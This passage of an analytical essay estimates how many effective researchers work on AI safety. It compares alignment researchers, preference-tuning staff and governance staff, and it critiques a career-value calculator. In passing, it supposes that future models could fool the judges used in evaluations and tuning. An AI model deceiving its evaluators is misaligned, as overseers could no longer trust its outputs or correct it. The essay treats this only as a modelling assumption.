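In all three rows, the dedicated researchers as a group count for 1.6 times as much as the tuning staff, and one member of the tuning staff counts for 0.375 of a dedicated researcher. These ratios stay the same whenever both groups have the same p and R, because the discount then multiplies both by the same number. A pessimist who applies one p to the whole field gives all alignment work less weight, but has no more reason than an optimist to single out preference tuning.

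Shared pessimism even weakens the case for moving people between the groups. A tuning engineer who becomes an average dedicated researcher adds 0.34 of a reference researcher to the total under the middle beliefs, but less than 0.08 under the pessimist's. If she moved to work that matched the reference researcher's, she would add 0.80 under the middle beliefs and 0.95 under the pessimist's. The pessimist should therefore care much more about whether someone's work would still be useful after the failure than about whether they work on "safety" or "product".

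There are reasons to give the groups different values. Preference tuning depends on someone being able to judge a model's outputs. More than a third of the FTEs in McAleese's table are at organisations that he classes under interpretability or evaluations, and some of that work would fail for other reasons. Tuning staff may also be less likely to move to relevant work after a breakdown, since their employers want them to improve products. These assumed values reflect both reasons:

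| Group | p | R | Weight | Effective headcount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated researchers | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.58 | 346 |
| Tuning staff | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 168 |

The total falls only from 530 to 514, because the dedicated researchers gain 19 and the tuning staff lose 36, so a reader estimating how much useful work the whole field is doing can ignore the change. But the ratio between the groups rises from 1.6 to 2.1, which matters to a funder choosing between them.

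Someone might object that evaluations also stop being informative once models can fool their judges, so the dedicated researchers should also have a p of 0.4. They would then count for 307, and the ratio would be 1.8. So about half of the gap that opened up comes from what people would do after a breakdown, and doesn't depend on preference tuning being more likely to fail.

The groups' effective headcounts can also differ because their work ages at different rates. If tuning staff produce mostly datasets that each new model makes obsolete, h might be 0.6 for them, and their effective headcount would fall from 168 to 126. This drop is larger than the one from 204 to 168, and estimating it requires no assumptions about superhuman systems.

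### What one more researcher adds

An effective headcount can also help estimate what one more person would achieve. Hazem (2026), a first-year student choosing a career, built a calculator for this and explained it in *What is the Expected Value of Working on AI Safety*. Hazem assumes that each doubling of the field's cumulative effort removes 5% of the remaining risk of an AI catastrophe. The 5% is the low end of the 5–10% that a reader suggested in the comment mentioned earlier, and Hazem is less confident in it than in any other input.

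In the default case, a student graduates in 2029 and has about 3.6 working years before AGI arrives. Junior researchers produce less than average, so the calculator counts each of the first two years as 0.3 of a year and the rest as 0.7:

2 × 0.3 + 1.6 × 0.7 = 1.7 researcher-years

The field's total is about 15,000. Adding 1.7 to it is a very small fraction of a doubling:

log₂(1 + 1.7 / 15,000) = 0.000164

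1 − 0.95^0.000164 = 0.0000084

The student therefore removes about 8.4 millionths of whatever risk there is.

Suppose now that everyone's work gets the same weight, w. The student's 1.7 years become 1.7w and the field's 15,000 become 15,000w. The fraction inside the logarithm is unchanged, so the discount cancels out. It doesn't cancel for a student whose work would fully carry over, because only the field's total shrinks. That student's contribution is 1.7 / 15,000w, which is larger by a factor of 1/w. With aim and ageing set aside, w is the 1 − d of the three sets of beliefs:

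| Beliefs | w | Risk removed by a typical student (millionths) | Risk removed if the work fully carries over (millionths) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist | 0.96 | 8.4 | 8.7 |
| Middle | 0.85 | 8.4 | 9.9 |
| Pessimist | 0.19 | 8.4 | 44 |

The student's choice of work makes little difference on an optimist's estimate, but on a pessimist's, one kind of work counts for more than five times as much as the other, as long as that kind exists and the student can do it.

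This seems to contradict Hazem, who writes that the result is near zero for anyone who believes today's research is useless against future systems. But that belief would change the 5%, not the weight. Someone who thinks effort barely affects the risk should lower the 5%, which lowers every figure in the table, while someone who thinks much of the effort will be lost before it reaches future systems should lower w. At w = 0 the calculation is undefined because it divides zero by zero.

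Ageing doesn't cancel in the same way, because the field's past work has already lost some of its value and the student's hasn't. If the field grows 21% a year and work loses 10.5% of its value a year (5.4% per six-month generation), two-thirds of the field's past work is still useful. If all 15,000 researcher-years were in the past, the student would add 1.5 times as much as the calculator shows. The true multiple is probably smaller, because the 15,000 may include years that nobody has worked yet. The calculator uses McAleese's total of 1,100 people as the size of the field, and a field that grew steadily at 21% a year to that size would have worked only about 6,300 person-years so far.

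*Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research* reaches a similar result from the opposite direction, dividing what the whole field might achieve by the number of researchers. Its middle estimate is that the field has a 50% chance of reducing the risk by 5%, with about 500 billion years of life at stake. That comes to 12.5 billion years, or 5 million for each of 2,500 researchers. One reader asked whether most of these people work on product safety, and whether the estimated risk reduction already accounted for that. The author replied that roughly 2,000 people work on AI safety now, and that anyone who thinks only 200 of them do worthwhile work could adjust the estimate.

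Dividing by a tenth as many people doesn't change the average number of years saved per researcher, because the calculation assumes the same total achievement for the field however many people it counts. Each useful researcher then saves 50 million years and the others save none, so the average across all of them is still 5 million. To lower the average, an estimator has to claim that the field will achieve less than a 50% chance of a 5% reduction, so the reader was right to ask what those figures already included.

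One of Hazem's readers objected, much as critics of RLHF have, that a lot of past safety research did harm by making AI easier to sell. The reader added that work on aligning current models might also crowd out more important long-term work. Hazem suggested a 90% chance that each doubling lowers the risk by 10% and a 10% chance that it raises the risk by 10%, for an average reduction of 8%. Because the objection is mainly about work that companies can sell, it would be better to lower the aim of the tuning staff alone than to apply that split to the whole field. Lowering their aim from 0.3 to 0.2 reduces their middle total from 204 to 136.

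### Comparing technical and governance work

Governance looks like the larger field, with McAleese's 500 non-technical FTEs against the middle case's 326 dedicated researchers, only because the 500 has not been discounted. A fair comparison requires some idea of how quickly governance work becomes outdated.

No single discount rate will fit all the non-technical work, because a forecast of when AGI will arrive may be out of date within months, while a statute can last for generations. The non-technical table in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* adds up to 489 FTEs. Organisations labelled as governance have 223, research organisations 161 and advocacy groups 79, and the rest work on forecasting, support for whistleblowers and monitoring AI companies.

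The best evidence on how long laws last comes from American referendums. *How long do policy changes matter* summarises a study of more than 800 state policies that voters narrowly passed or rejected since 1900. Comparing the two groups is close to an experiment, because they should otherwise be alike. A century later, just under 80% of the policies that passed were in force, compared with just under 40% of those that failed, many of which passed on a later attempt. The effect of winning the vote has a half-life of about 50 years.

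An effective headcount ignores what others would have done, so the 80% is a better guide to it than the gap between 80% and 40%. If the rate of loss were constant, 80% after a century would mean losing about 0.2% a year, so h over two years would be above 0.99.

AI policy has been much less stable. President Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI safety on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office (Mondaq, *U.S. Artificial Intelligence Law Update*, 2026). Colorado passed the first general state law on AI in 2024, but the governor signed a replacement on 14 May 2026 that the privacy group EPIC says removed many important safety and testing requirements (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*, 2026). The original had not yet taken effect and was due to do so on 30 June. National Law Review's *U.S. AI Law* (2026) describes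 the new version as a narrower law about consequential automated decisions.

Other AI laws have held up. California's law on frontier models took effect in January 2026 and requires developers to publish their risk management plans and report serious safety incidents. In December 2025, Trump had signed an order threatening states with lawsuits and the loss of federal money over their AI laws. Six months later, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump tried to block states from regulating AI* (2026), the White House had given no sign of carrying out either threat, and state lawmakers had introduced more AI bills than the year before. A bill in Illinois borrowed from the California and New York laws on preventing catastrophes. This is a reason to give governance a fairly high R, since work on one state's law can survive in another's even if the original doesn't last.

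The referendum study is only partly relevant. Policies lasted less well when interest in them could be expected to grow after the vote, and interest in AI is growing. Its author also suspects that company policies are less durable than laws, which matters for governance staff who work on voluntary commitments. A federal law could also override many state laws. The proposed FRONTIER Act would bar new obligations on developers in areas such as auditing and incident reporting, although one of its sponsors now wants more protective state laws to stand.

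A law can also stay in force when it no longer serves its purpose. California's applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. After two years, a developer could match a model at the threshold with about 10²⁵ operations at the slow rate, or 3 × 10²² at the fast rate. Models as capable as those that lawmakers had in mind could then fall outside the law.

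Lawmakers can lower a threshold, and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommends designing thresholds that governments can easily update. The need for such updates is a form of upkeep, so it belongs in h. But *The Closing Window* also describes a point at which no threshold would work, for example if a single consumer graphics chip were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. The chance of such a breakdown by the time of the target system belongs in p. Governance based on computing power therefore has the same two weaknesses as preference tuning.

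These calculations give the 500 governance staff the same aim as the dedicated researchers, 0.8. The other inputs are assumptions as well:

| Assumption about governance work | h | p | R | Effective headcount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing ages or fails | 1 | 0 | any | 400 |
| Ages more slowly than technical work, fails slightly less often and keeps more after a failure | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 331 |
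| Ages and fails exactly like technical work | 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.4 | 272 |

The technical figure of 326 is below the first two of these results and above the last, so we can't tell from this comparison which field is smaller. The middle row seems the most reasonable, since many laws last but the facts they depend on change. It puts governance at 331, almost equal to the technical figure, but that result depends on the value used for aim. Many recent state laws deal with biased hiring software or with chatbots that manipulate children, and staff who work on them do little to prevent a catastrophe. If the average aim in governance were 0.6, the 331 would fall to 248.

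### Checks for a reviewer

A reviewer should check for double discounting first, because it can't be detected from the arithmetic. Suppose a pessimist gives the tuning staff an aim of 0.3 "because none of this will work on a superintelligence", a doubt that p = 0.9 already covers. If the pessimist would give 0.6 without that doubt, the tuning staff should count for 91 instead of 46. The reviewer should ask for the reason behind every low aim and move any part that concerns transfer out of the aim.

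A one-sided discount is easier to spot. Each factor should appear on both sides of a comparison, or the estimator should explain why it doesn't. The governance comparison fails this test if only the technical researchers have weights, and a career estimate fails it if it discounts the newcomer but not the field. A pessimist who multiplies the student's 1.7 years by 0.19 but doesn't discount the field's 15,000 gets 1.6 millionths instead of 8.4, and might wrongly conclude from that alone that technical safety is a poor career choice.

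The 530 is the number of people working now, but the calculator's input is in researcher-years, so entering 530 in place of 15,000 makes the student look about 28 times as valuable. The calculator's field of 1,100 also includes governance staff and leaves out most people who tune models, so an average weight for the 1,600 people in this estimate doesn't apply to it. Finally, the calculator multiplies its result by 30% to allow for the chance that someone equally good would have taken the job. An effective headcount includes no such adjustment, so figures with and without it aren't comparable.

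Precise results deserve suspicion when their inputs are guesses. Hazem estimated that the student's career was worth $13.6 million in donations to GiveWell's charities. That figure assumed a 0.75% default risk of catastrophe, which the post attributed to Samotsvety, a group of forecasters. A member of the group then pointed out that its actual estimate, from 2022, was 25%, or 33 times as high. Hazem couldn't work out where the 0.75% had come from, warned that other numbers were probably wrong, and now endorses the post only as an illustration of what sceptical assumptions imply. The forecaster, however, thought the other inputs he had checked looked reasonable.

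Recalculating one result by hand can catch other mistakes. According to the post, lowering the effect of a doubling from 5% to 3% reduces the value of the career from $5.1 million a year to $1 million, but if nothing else changes, it should fall only to about $3 million. The estimate for the two groups includes figures such as 326 and 204 so that readers can check the arithmetic, but a published version should round the total to 500.

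It should also give a range, and the range should cover the inputs that matter most. Varying only p between 0.1 and 0.25, with R at 0.4, gives totals of 530 to 587, which makes the estimate look far more certain than it is. Suppose instead that the number of tuning staff is equally likely to be 500, 1,000 or 2,000, that their aim is equally likely to be 0.15, 0.3 or 0.6, and that the two are independent. On the middle beliefs, there is a 78% chance that the tuning staff count for between 102 and 408. Their average is 278, not 204, because doubling an input adds more than halving it takes away. With the dedicated researchers included, the rounded totals are:

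| Beliefs | Average total | Range with a 78% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Optimist | 680 | 480–830 |
| Middle | 600 | 430–730 |
| Pessimist | 140 | 96–160 |

The optimist's range overlaps heavily with the middle one, so an estimator could merge those two rows without losing much. The pessimist's row should stay separate. If the three sets of beliefs are given probabilities of 40%, 40% and 20%, the average is about 540, but a reader who saw only that number wouldn't know there is a one-in-five chance of a figure near 140.
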